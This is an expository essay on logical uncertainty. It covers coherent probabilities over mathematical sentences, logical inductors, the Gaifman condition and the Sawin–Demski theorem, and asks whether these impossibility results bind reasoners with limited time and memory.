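# Do impossibility theorems about logical uncertainty apply to reasoners with limited resources?

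## Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

A reasoner is logically uncertain about a statement when what it knows already settles whether the statement is true, but it hasn't worked out the answer. Mathematicians with hunches about unproved conjectures are in this position, as are programmers guessing what a long program will print. Logicians, statisticians and computer scientists have tried for decades to work out what probabilities such a reasoner should assign, and some have proved impossibility theorems of the form "no reasoner can have properties A, B and C together." However, the proofs assume unlimited time and memory, which no actual reasoner has, and many concern only the reasoner's opinions in the limit of infinitely many steps. Do such theorems apply to a reasoner with limited time and memory, which must stop at a deadline and act on whatever it believes by then?

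A quick argument that impossibility theorems apply to reasoners with limited resources is that a reasoner with a time limit is a special case of a reasoner without one, so if no program can do something, no time-limited program can do it either. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* uses this argument. Its main theorem is that, on a broad class of outcome spaces, no program can compute probabilities that add up properly over finitely many exclusive outcomes but not over infinitely many. The paper concludes that bounded agents cannot have credences of that kind. A quick argument against applying the theorems is that some of the properties A, B and C describe only the infinite limit, so a reasoner that stops after a thousand steps neither has nor lacks them. Deciding which argument is right for a particular theorem requires a fairly exact understanding of its terms.

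### A far digit of π

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives each of the ten digits about a 1/10 chance of being the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, as most people would. The digit is fixed, and the 1/10 reflects only the fact that nobody has the computing power to find it. For a very large number N that nobody has tried dividing by anything, Yuan suggests 1/ln N as the probability that it is prime. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, consider a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion threes high, and ask whether its first digit is a 1. Nobody is ever likely to know, but powers of 3 begin with a 1 about 30.1% of the time, so 0.301 looks like the only reasonable probability.

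Uncertainty about mathematical statements differs from uncertainty about the physical world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the central paper in this field, illustrates the difference with a computer whose program is known. Someone may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, in which case they have to look at the coin. They may also be unsure because the program computes a distant digit of π that they have not had time to work out themselves, in which case they only have to think for longer.

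Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin toss but not about a digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of φ. If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to "not φ" forces the probability of φ to be 0. Assigning φ a probability of 1/10 therefore violates the laws of probability in both cases. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to Good in 1950.

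The technical name for obeying all the rules is coherence. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, define it relative to a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent if

- P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem,
- P(φ) = 0 whenever φ is contradictory,
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for every pair of sentences.

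The other familiar rules follow, such as that the probabilities of φ and its negation sum to 1. The first condition makes a coherent P certain in advance of the output of every program that ever stops, because the step-by-step record of the program's run amounts to a proof of what it printed. A coherent reasoner can be unsure only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so it cannot be unsure about a digit of π. Coherence describes what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever, a condition the literature calls logical omniscience.

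### "For every" and "there is"

The impossibility theorems depend on how a claim combines "for every" with "there is". A Π1 sentence has the form "for every n, R(n)", where a finite computation can check each R(n). One example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer can check any one even number by trying every pair of smaller primes. A search through 4, 6, 8 and so on will eventually reach a counterexample if the conjecture is false, but will never end if it is true. Every false Π1 sentence therefore has a finite refutation, while a true one may have no proof.

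A Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that R(n, m)", where R is again checkable. One example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. Another is "this program halts on every input", which means that for every input n there is a number of steps m after which the program has stopped.

Searching is much less useful for a Π2 sentence, because running examples can neither prove nor refute it. If the program has run for a year on input 17, it may halt tomorrow or it may never halt. We would see it halt, but no amount of watching could show that it never will, because "the program never halts on input 17" is a claim about every number of steps, and so is itself a Π1 sentence.

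### Computing a probability and approaching one

A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. The definition doesn't limit the number of steps or the amount of memory, so a function can be computable even if calculating its output would take billions of years. If the output is a real number, such as a probability, the program also takes a margin of error as input and must return a number within that margin of the true value.

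Being computably approximable is a weaker property. *Uniform Coherence* defines it using a program M that takes a stage number n and a sentence φ and returns an estimate Mₙ(φ). The program approximates P if, for every sentence φ, the estimates converge to P(φ) as n increases. This means that for any positive margin, however small, there is a stage after which the estimates stay within that margin of P(φ). The definition doesn't require any way to find that stage.

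*Logical Induction* illustrates the difference with a crude example. A reasoner starts by assigning every sentence probability 0, goes through all possible proofs one by one, and raises a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit, every theorem has probability 1 and every other sentence has probability 0. But a sentence still at 0 on day one million may have no proof, or its proof may turn up the next day, and its probability is the same in both cases.

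Reaching a coherent distribution in the limit is possible, and Garrabrant and colleagues credit Abram Demski with a 2012 algorithm that does it. But coherence in the limit places almost no demands on the probabilities assigned along the way. For example, a scheme could assign 100% both to the claim that a slow program returns 0 on input 7 and to the claim that it returns 1 on input 7, correct itself when the program finishes, and still have a coherent limit. In the Benford paper, Garrabrant and colleagues add that the probability for each question a proof can settle ends up at 0 or 1. If a question belongs to a class of which a quarter have turned out true, the sensible quick guess is 25%. Useful probabilities like this one appear only at finite times, not in the limit.

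One response is to consider a sequence of different sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and take the limit of the probability each receives at its own stage, Mₙ(φₙ), rather than follow a single sentence through all the stages. *Uniform Coherence*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, requires these probabilities to approach 1 if the sentences are all theorems and a fast program can list them, however long their proofs are. The requirement still concerns a limit, but a scheme can no longer meet it by waiting until it finds a proof of each sentence.

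### The program that does the opposite

No program can compute a coherent distribution outright, because no program can sort all sentences into two classes with every provable sentence in one and every refutable sentence in the other (the inseparability lemma). The lemma holds for any consistent theory strong enough to describe how programs run, including Peano arithmetic if it is consistent.

To prove that no such sorter exists, suppose that a program S stops on every sentence, returning YES for every provable one and NO for every refutable one. (For sentences that are neither, either answer will do.) Let Q be a program that contains S and, by a standard trick, a copy of its own source code. Q runs S on the sentence "Q outputs 1", then prints 0 if S returns YES and 1 if S returns NO. Since S always stops, so does Q. If S returned YES, then Q printed 0, and the record of that run refutes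 "Q outputs 1", so S should have returned NO. If S returned NO, then Q printed 1, and the record proves the sentence, so S should have returned YES. Both cases contradict the assumption that S answers correctly on every provable or refutable sentence.

Scott Aaronson gives a version about programs in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. His "Consistent Guessing Problem" asks for a program that always stops and predicts whether any given program will accept or reject. It may guess either way about programs that run forever. The same do-the-opposite construction shows that no such program exists. Aaronson then derives Rosser's theorem of 1936, that no consistent formal system of this strength can settle every sentence. If one could, a program could solve the Consistent Guessing Problem by searching for a proof or disproof of "this program accepts". He later noted that Kleene's 1967 textbook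 contains basically the same argument.

The lemma is stronger than Turing's result that no program can tell in general whether other programs halt, because it shows that programs also fail at the sorter's easier job. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that access to a consistent guesser, if one existed, would not in general be enough to solve the halting problem.

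Since no program can correctly sort theorems from refutable sentences, no coherent P is computable. If one were, a program could compute P(φ) to within 1/4 and return YES when the estimate was above 1/2 and NO otherwise. This would sort them correctly, because a coherent P gives theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0.

That argument uses very little of coherence. It still works if a reasoner only has to assign probabilities above 0.6 to every theorem and below 0.4 to every refutable sentence, even if its probabilities are otherwise incoherent. Computing those probabilities to within 0.1 would also give a sorter, so allowing approximation doesn't avoid the result. However, the requirement covers every sentence of every length, and S has unlimited time for each one.

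### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

If full coherence is out of reach, reasoners need a different standard. The usual argument for coherence, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that someone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. This standard is too demanding for mathematics, because a bookie can make a Dutch book just by knowing one theorem that the other person doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but restrict which bookies the reasoner has to withstand.

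"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that publishes prices. On day n, the price Pₙ(φ), between \$0 and \$1, is its probability for φ, and it has to buy or sell shares at that price. A share in φ is worth \$1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Theorems become available gradually. In the standard example, the list available on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are programs that place orders each day, and the time a trader takes on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n. A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never turns a large purchase into a large sale.

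Before anyone knows which sentences are true, a trader's holdings have no single value. The definition therefore uses their value under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is compatible, by propositional logic, with the theorems on the list so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

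Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Its possible losses grow until the theorem appears on the list. Every share it holds is then worth a dollar, and the trader exploits the market by gaining 50 cents a day from then on, without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but leave both φ and ψ undecided. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost \$5 together. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the package is worth at least \$10, because at least one of the two holdings must pay. If those prices persist, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

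Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce prices that meet the criterion. Each day their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one big trader, giving each a limited budget and giving later ones less weight. It then searches for prices at which the big trader's order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out true. Such prices exist because each trader's orders change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. The big trader's total gain therefore stays below a dollar. If any single trader could exploit the market, the big trader would exploit it too, so no trader can.

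The criterion implies that a logical inductor's prices converge and that their limit is coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then make 10 cents a day forever. Other results concern prices along sequences of finite days. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows and always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n it prints 0, 1 or 2" can be written down quickly, and its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the run that would verify it finishes long after day n. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price on day n of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

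None of this constrains the prices on any particular day. Someone could replace the first million days of a logical inductor's prices with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make more than a finite sum in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes resources and has no way to determine which questions are worth computing time, and that its guarantees hold in the limit or come with poor convergence bounds. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

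### Seventeen wishes

Nobody knows what a correct theory of logical uncertainty would look like, so researchers can only judge a proposal by whether it has the properties they want. *Logical Induction* collects 17 such properties from the literature.

| No. | Desideratum | What it asks for | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program assigns the probabilities and refines them over time | Yes |
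| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The beliefs approached with infinite time are coherent | Yes |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Recognized logical relations shape beliefs before any proof arrives | Yes |
| 4 | Statistical patterns | Lacking better knowledge, go by how often similar claims are true | Yes |
| 5 | Calibration | Claims given probability p come true about that often | Yes |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme beliefs without proof | Yes |
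| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | With enough time, predict as well as an ideal, uncomputable predictor | Yes |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | Introspection | Know what one knows | Yes |
| 11 | Self-trust | Expect one's later beliefs to be more accurate | Yes |
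| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book in practice | Yes |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Seeing all the examples leads to certainty in a universal claim | No |
| 14 | Efficiency | Fast enough to use | No |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Spend effort on the claims that matter to a decision | No |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false | Unclear |
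| 17 | Old evidence | Credit a new theory for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

The logical induction algorithm meets desiderata 1 to 12. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to meet only 1 and 12, then proved that 2 to 11 follow. They take this as evidence that the logical induction criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. They concede that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm meets some of the twelve, since several hold only asymptotically.

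Each wish on a wish list for a theory can sound reasonable on its own, yet people could spend years looking for a system that satisfies them all when none can exist. Impossibility theorems show which wishes conflict, so that at least one has to be dropped. Even number 1 on the list, which looks too obvious to mention, rules out a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, because no program can approximate the proposal's probabilities. The best-known conflict concerns whether a reasoner can come to believe every true universal claim. Will Sawin and Abram Demski found it at a workshop in July 2013, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, announced the result in *New report* (2014).

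The theorems leave open which wish to give up. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up number 13. Someone who cares more about generalizing from examples than about coherence could choose differently, and no proof rules that out. A wish can also be weakened, which is how much of the list came about. Numbers 2 and 3 are weaker versions of full coherence, which no computable reasoner can achieve. Number 12 is the Dutch book argument restricted to bookies with limited computing power.

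How much a conflict between wishes matters to a reasoner with limited resources depends on how the wishes are worded. Number 1 allows any amount of computing time, number 2 describes beliefs after infinite time, and number 13 concerns a reasoner that has seen all of infinitely many examples. Someone who wants a program to give usable probabilities by a deadline is not asking for exactly any of these. Their version of number 2 might be that, after a billion steps, the probabilities of any two sentences under 100 characters that the program has recognized as mutually exclusive should sum to no more than 1.01. A finite restatement of a theorem puts explicit bounds like these on every quantifier, running time and proof length, and the result may or may not still be a theorem.

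## Believing every true universal claim

Suppose someone checks Goldbach's conjecture for 4, 6, 8 and so on and never finds an exception. They should presumably grow more confident, and if they could check every even number, they should end up certain. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as desideratum 13, one of those their own algorithm fails to meet.

The logician Haim Gaifman put the idea into an equation in 1964. The Gaifman condition requires that

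P(for every n, R(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(R(0) and R(1) and … and R(n)).

Adding a conjunct never raises the probability on the right, so the limit exists. In a coherent distribution the left side can't be larger than this limit, because the universal claim implies each of the finite conjunctions. Coherence alone allows the left side to be smaller, and the Gaifman condition rules that out.

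### What the condition is good for

Let p be the left side and q the right side. After a reasoner has seen that R(0) to R(n) all hold, Bayes' theorem gives the universal claim a probability of p divided by P(R(0) and … and R(n)), which tends to p/q. If p and q are equal and positive, the reasoner's confidence tends to 1. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.4, it tends to 75%, so a reasoner who has seen a trillion white swans and no others is still at most 75% sure that all swans are white. If p is 0, the probability stays at 0 however many white swans the reasoner sees.

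Learning universal claims from examples therefore takes both the Gaifman condition and a positive starting probability. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove that distributions with both properties exist for higher-order logic, which can express most everyday mathematics, and that these distributions learn true universal claims in the limit. To justify the positive starting probability, they appeal to Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1843 principle that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen, which implies that anything possible must have a probability above zero.

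If a sentence counts as possible whenever the axioms don't refute it, then requiring every possible sentence to have a positive probability contradicts the Gaifman condition, as Hutter and colleagues point out. For example, let C be the sentence "no proof in Peano arithmetic ends in a contradiction", which is Π1 because a program can check any one proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove C if it is consistent. It therefore doesn't refute "not C", so "not C" needs a positive probability. But for any particular n, the axioms prove that no proof of up to n characters ends in a contradiction, because a program can check all of them. The finite conjunctions all have probability 1, so the Gaifman condition gives C probability 1 and "not C" probability 0.

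Hutter and colleagues settle for a weaker rule, which guarantees a positive probability only to sentences that hold in some interpretation where any two different functions differ at an object the language can name. In arithmetic, this excludes interpretations with extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. "Not C" is true only in these interpretations, where the length of the contradictory proof is one of the extra numbers.

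### Certainty about all of arithmetic

In 1982, Gaifman and Marc Snir used the condition in a framework that requires much more than desideratum 13. They wanted to assign probabilities to scientific hypotheses, which usually need some arithmetic. They took the language of arithmetic, added predicates for observable things, such as "swan number x is white", and allowed only interpretations whose numbers are the ordinary 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sentence that is true in all of these interpretations gets probability 1. Since the interpretations differ only in the added predicates, every truth of pure arithmetic gets probability 1, including Goldbach's conjecture if it is true and its negation if it isn't.

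Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, judge this framework by two conditions that Hilary Putnam set for a logic of induction. The language should be rich enough for science, and the probabilities should be accessible enough to reason with, ideally computable. Gaifman and Snir's probabilities fall far short of the second condition. No program can approximate them, and no formula of arithmetic can define them, however many alternating quantifiers it has. This follows from Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truths. If a formula defined P, then "P(x) = 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and one could use it to construct a sentence that is true if and only if it is false.

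Gaifman and Snir knew this, and proposed to call a distribution definable if a formula defines its values on simple observational sentences such as "swan 50 is white and swan 51 is not", because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetic, which was the reason for having a rich language. Someone who wants the probability of a harder sentence would still have to know which sentences of arithmetic are true.

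Mercier and colleagues also claim that fixing the numbers in advance already implies the Gaifman condition. This is correct and almost immediate for pure arithmetic, because every probability is then 1 or 0 according to whether the sentence is true, and a universal claim is true exactly when all its instances are. The claim is wrong for sentences about swans. The framework's other two axioms require certainty about whatever holds in every interpretation, and addition over two exclusive sentences. The proof uses a false lemma, which says that probabilities obeying these two axioms must also add up over infinitely many exclusive possibilities.

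A counterexample uses one world for each n, in which swan n is black and all the others are white. Because there are only countably many sentences, there is an infinite subsequence of these worlds along which each sentence is either true from some point on or false from some point on. A sentence gets probability 1 if it is true from some point on and 0 otherwise. These probabilities obey both axioms, since every world in the sequence has only the ordinary numbers. "Swan k is white" gets probability 1 for every k, but "every swan is white" gets probability 0. The results about undefinability don't depend on the lemma.

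Another of their theorems goes in the other direction and matters more here. It covers any distribution that is coherent relative to Peano arithmetic, with no restriction on the interpretations, and that satisfies the Gaifman condition. Such a distribution gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1, for the same reason that it gives C probability 1. The Gaifman condition also makes the probability of a sentence of the form "there is an n such that for every m, R(n, m)" the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer disjunctions of Π1 sentences, such as "for every m, R(0, m), or for every m, R(1, m)". Each Π1 sentence has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the same holds for the whole sentence. The same step works for three alternating quantifiers, then four, and so on. A reasoner who accepts the axioms and applies the Gaifman condition to all sentences is therefore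 certain of every arithmetical truth, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities.

Mercier and colleagues themselves propose requiring certainty only about what Peano arithmetic proves. This is coherence as defined earlier, and some coherent distributions are definable. One can be built by a procedure that goes through all sentences in order. It accepts each sentence unless that sentence contradicts the axioms together with what has already been accepted, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. This requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. The probabilities that a program with a halting oracle can compute are exactly those that an ordinary program can approximate in the limit, so the distribution is computably approximable. Averaging several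 such distributions gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can produce lower bounds that rise towards the true probability of every sentence under a coherent distribution. Such bounds would at least let us say "the probability is 0.6 or more". But a lower bound on the probability of "not φ" gives an upper bound on the probability of φ, so the program could close in on P(φ) from both sides and compute it, which is impossible because no coherent distribution is computable.

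They conclude that a function computable only in the limit is as useless to finite beings as one that nobody can define. This seems right about the limit itself. But a program that approaches a limit also produces an estimate at every stage, and these estimates can be good or bad whether or not anyone can tell how close they are to the limit.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Desideratum 13 requires certainty only about true Π1 sentences, which is far less than certainty about all of arithmetic. A halting oracle could identify these sentences, because a Π1 sentence is false exactly when the search for a counterexample halts. *Agent Simulates Predictor Using Second Level Oracles* treats a theory whose axioms include all true Π1 sentences as a formal system that can consult a halting oracle. Since a computably approximable distribution can use every answer a halting oracle gives, there is no obvious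 reason why it couldn't be certain of every true Π1 sentence.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that this certainty has a price. One version of their theorem makes three assumptions:

- A program M produces estimates that converge to P(φ) for every sentence φ.
- P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.
- If P(A) = 1 and the axioms prove that A rules out B, then P(B) = 0.

The conclusion is that P gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some true Π2 sentences. The proof has four steps.

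1. Every false Π2 sentence gets probability 0. Suppose "for every n there is an m such that R(n, m)" is false. Then it fails for some particular n, say 17, so "for every m, not R(17, m)" is true. That is a Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It rules out the Π2 sentence, which therefore has probability 0.

2. Now suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a probability of at least 0.01. (Any other positive number would do.) Then the probability of a Π2 sentence would be 0 if it was false and at least 0.01 if it was true, with nothing in between.

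3. A program with a halting oracle could tell these two cases apart. For N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it asks the oracle whether a search for a later stage, at which M's estimate differs from the stage-N estimate by more than 0.0025, would ever succeed. The estimates converge, so for some N the answer is no. The estimate at that stage is within 0.0025 of the limit, so it is at most 0.0025 if the sentence is false and at least 0.0075 if it is true.

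4. But no program with a halting oracle can decide which Π2 sentences are true. The do-the-opposite trick works for programs with oracles just as it does for ordinary ones, so no program with a halting oracle can tell in general whether other programs with halting oracles halt. And "this oracle program halts" amounts to "there is a record of a finished run such that, for every m, none of the programs that the oracle declared endless has stopped within m steps." The negation of that is a Π2 sentence. Deciding Π2 sentences would therefore settle whether oracle programs halt, which is impossible.

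So for any positive level, however low, some true Π2 sentence has a probability below it.

### A true sentence with probability zero

In their abstract on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Sawin and Demski claim "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for "some short true Π2 statements". Under the three assumptions above, one can even write down a single true Π2 sentence whose probability is exactly 0.

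Let D be a program that contains M and, like the program Q in the proof of the inseparability lemma, a copy of its own source code. D carries out a series of searches. Let φ be the sentence "D completes every search". In search k, D looks for a stage later than k at which M's estimate for φ is below 1/k. When it finds one, it moves on to search k + 1. The sentence φ is Π2 because it means that for every k there is a number of steps after which D has completed search k.

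Suppose φ is false. Then some search, say number 50, never ends, so M's estimates for φ are at least 1/50 at every stage after the 50th, and P(φ) is at least 1/50. But false Π2 sentences get probability 0, so φ must be true. D therefore completes every search, which means that for every k, M's estimate for φ is below 1/k at some stage after k. Since the estimates converge, their limit P(φ) must be 0.

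This also explains the word "short" in the abstract, since φ needs little more room than it takes to write down M.

φ is quite ordinary in form. D works through a queue of jobs, and φ states that D finishes each one. But the jobs are about the reasoner's own future estimates, which few people need to know about. The theorem doesn't imply that a reasoner with certainty about Π1 sentences must disbelieve the twin prime conjecture or doubt that some sorting program always halts. Someone could write the right answers to ten chosen Π2 questions into M by hand. The new M would have its own D and φ, but it would be right about those ten questions.

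### How much coherence to assume

Garrabrant and colleagues describe Sawin and Demski's assumption as "a very weak form" of coherence, combined with non-dogmatism (no extreme beliefs without proof). The rule used above, that certainty in A means probability 0 for whatever A rules out, is so weak that even a poor reasoner can satisfy it. Suppose a reasoner gives every Π1 sentence probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and gives every other sentence probability 0 from the start. This reasoner meets all three assumptions, even though it disbelieves every theorem that isn't a Π1 sentence.

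If P must be fully coherent, the assumptions contradict each other, so no such P exists. Garrabrant and colleagues state that desiderata 1, 2 and 13 (computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity) cannot all hold together. One can prove this by giving the do-the-opposite program a halting oracle.

Full coherence adds the rule that whatever follows from a sentence with probability 1 also has probability 1. Suppose a sentence of the form "there is an n such that for every m, R(n, m)" is true. Then for some particular n, "for every m, R(n, m)" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. The longer sentence follows from it, so it has probability 1 too. Now suppose Q uses the oracle, as in step 3, to compute the probability of "Q outputs 1" to within 1/4, then prints 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Whichever digit Q prints, the claim that it prints that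 digit is a true sentence of this form, because the record of the run includes the oracle's answers that certain programs never halt. That claim therefore has probability 1, and the claim that Q prints the other digit has probability 0. If Q printed 1, then "Q outputs 1" has probability 1, so Q's result was above 1/2 and it would have printed 0. If Q printed 0, then "Q outputs 1" has probability 0, so Q's result was below 1/2 and it would have printed 1.

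The 2013 proposal by Hutter and colleagues is coherent and satisfies the Gaifman condition, which is enough to explain why it has no computable approximation.

A coherent distribution that a program can approximate can't give every true universal claim a probability of even 99.9%. Let Q print the number from 1 to 100 that, as nearly as Q can compute, P gives the lowest probability of being printed. The hundred probabilities sum to at most 1, so the lowest is at most 0.01. Suppose Q prints 38. Then "Q prints 38" is true, but its probability is about 0.01 or less. It follows from a true Π1 sentence about the programs that the oracle declared endless, and a sentence can't be more probable than its consequences, so that Π1 sentence also has a probability of about 0.01 or less. With a million numbers instead of a hundred, the probability would be about one in a million. Every such distribution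 therefore gives some true universal claims probabilities close to 0.

### How logical inductors manage without certainty

A program computes a logical inductor's prices and their limit is coherent, so logical inductors can't satisfy desideratum 13. Suppose the price of "not C" fell towards zero, where C is again the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, spending no more than a dollar in total. The axioms never refute "not C", so assignments of true and false in which "not C" is true would always count when valuing the trader's holdings. In those assignments the holdings' value would grow without limit, while in the others the trader could lose at most a dollar. Logical inductors can't be exploited in this way, so the price of "not C" must stay above some positive number and the price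 of C must settle below \$1.

An older construction has the same feature. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes a process that starts with a set of axioms and keeps generating random programs. It reads each program's output as a list of sentences and adds the list to the set only if the two are consistent. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually adds it. A short program can print only "not C", and it has some chance of coming up before anything that contradicts it, so "not C" has a positive probability.

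*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower bound for this kind of probability, which is 2 to the power of minus the length of the program in bits. For a 100-bit program, that is less than one in 10³⁰, so a reasoner might be so close to certain of C that the remaining doubt wouldn't affect any decision. The bound doesn't show how much higher the actual probability is, and running the approximation to find out is infeasible. At stage t, the process searches each candidate list for contradictions for a number of steps equal to a tower of t twos, which is 65,536 at stage 4 and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ at stage 5.

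### No contradiction so far

A reasoner can remain unsure of C and still be almost certain of everything that C implies about particular proofs. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) gives the example of the sentences Cₙ, "Peano arithmetic is consistent on proofs of length up to n". Each Cₙ is a theorem if Peano arithmetic is consistent, but proving it by brute force means checking every possible proof up to that length, and the number of these grows exponentially with n. Garrabrant shows that under uniform coherence the probability of Cₙ nevertheless tends to 1 as n and the reasoner's computing time grow together.

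*Inductive Coherence* states a closely related requirement and gives a one-line proof. Suppose a fast program lists triples of sentences, and in each triple exactly one sentence is provably true. Garrabrant and colleagues require the nth triple's three probabilities at stage n to sum to almost 1 when n is large. If the nth triple consists of Cₙ and two copies of a contradiction, the probability of Cₙ must tend to 1, because the probability of a contradiction tends to 0.

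A uniformly coherent reasoner doesn't have to believe every true universal claim, because the probability of Cₙ can go to 1 as n grows while the probability of "for every n, Cₙ" stays bounded away from 1. A commenter on Garrabrant's post thought that it did, and concluded from Sawin and Demski's theorem that it must disbelieve some true Π2 claims. The theorem does imply this for a reasoner that believes every true universal claim. When a reply pointed out that the premise was wrong, the commenter agreed and called it a "silly mistake".

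The mistake is easy to make because the two statements seem equivalent. Suppose the probability of C settles at 90%. The limiting distribution then assigns a 10% probability to there being a proof that ends in a contradiction, but a probability of 0 to there being such a proof with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ characters, or fewer than any other number one could write down. The whole 10% belongs to interpretations of the axioms in which the proof's length is one of the extra "numbers" that Hutter and colleagues' weaker rule excludes.

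### What a bounded reasoner loses

The reasoner in the swan example never becomes more than 75% confident that "all swans are white", because p is 0.3 and q is 0.4. After it has seen n white swans, its probability that the next k will also be white is P(the first n + k are white) divided by P(the first n are white). The numerator is never below q, and the denominator tends to q, so the ratio tends to 1 no matter how large k is. A reasoner that has seen enough white swans will therefore be almost certain that the next trillion will be white. The remaining 25% is the probability it gives to a black swan that has no number and that nobody will ever reach.

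So bets on particular cases don't get worse. A bounded reasoner that will only ever deal with finitely many swans can act almost exactly as a reasoner with full certainty would.

A reasoner that is unsure of universal claims loses confidence in arguments that use them as premises. If an argument depends on a hundred universal lemmas, and the reasoner is 99% sure of each and treats them as independent, it is only about 37% sure that all of them hold. It could replace each lemma with a bounded version ("this holds for every n up to 10²⁰"), which may deserve a probability much closer to 1, but then it has to keep track of the bounds through the rest of the argument. Mathematicians state lemmas without bounds partly to avoid this. A reasoner that gives a true universal claim a probability of 1% may also decide that looking for a proof isn't worthwhile.

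The theorem also permits much more than it seems to when the reasoner's memory is finite. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a MIRI workshop, describes a mathematician who keeps only a limited set S of sentences in mind. The mathematician needs to give two equivalent sentences in S the same probability only if some proof of their equivalence uses no sentences outside S. For any single finite S, some program contains a table that gives 1 to every true sentence in S and 0 to every false one, including Π1 and Π2 sentences. Perhaps nobody knows which program it is, but Sawin and Demski's theorem doesn't rule it out.

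The theorem matters for how the tables for different sets fit together. Hahn wants one method that computes the probabilities for any S, and wants those probabilities to approach a coherent limit as S grows to include every sentence. A program can approximate that limit by working through larger and larger sets, so the limit can't give probability 1 to every true universal claim. Hahn also wants a sentence of length ℓ to have a probability of at least 2⁻ℓ unless coherence forces it to be 0, so "not C" always has a positive probability and C can't have probability 1.

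What happens as S grows forever may not matter to a reasoner with finite memory. Hutter and colleagues report some critics' view that real experience is always finite, so only statements about finite experience have practical relevance. They reply that it is usually much easier to prove something about the limit first and improve on it afterwards. That describes a lot of mathematics fairly, but it supports applying a theorem to bounded reasoners only if the result is actually improved, and the conflict disappears when the argument about D is given explicit bounds. A reasoner with enough time can check "D completes its first thousand searches within 10¹² steps" by running D, then assign the correct probability without giving up anything else. A reasoner with less time than the check requires may still get the answer wrong, but the cause is too little computing time, not its confidence in universal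 claims.

### Adding a deadline

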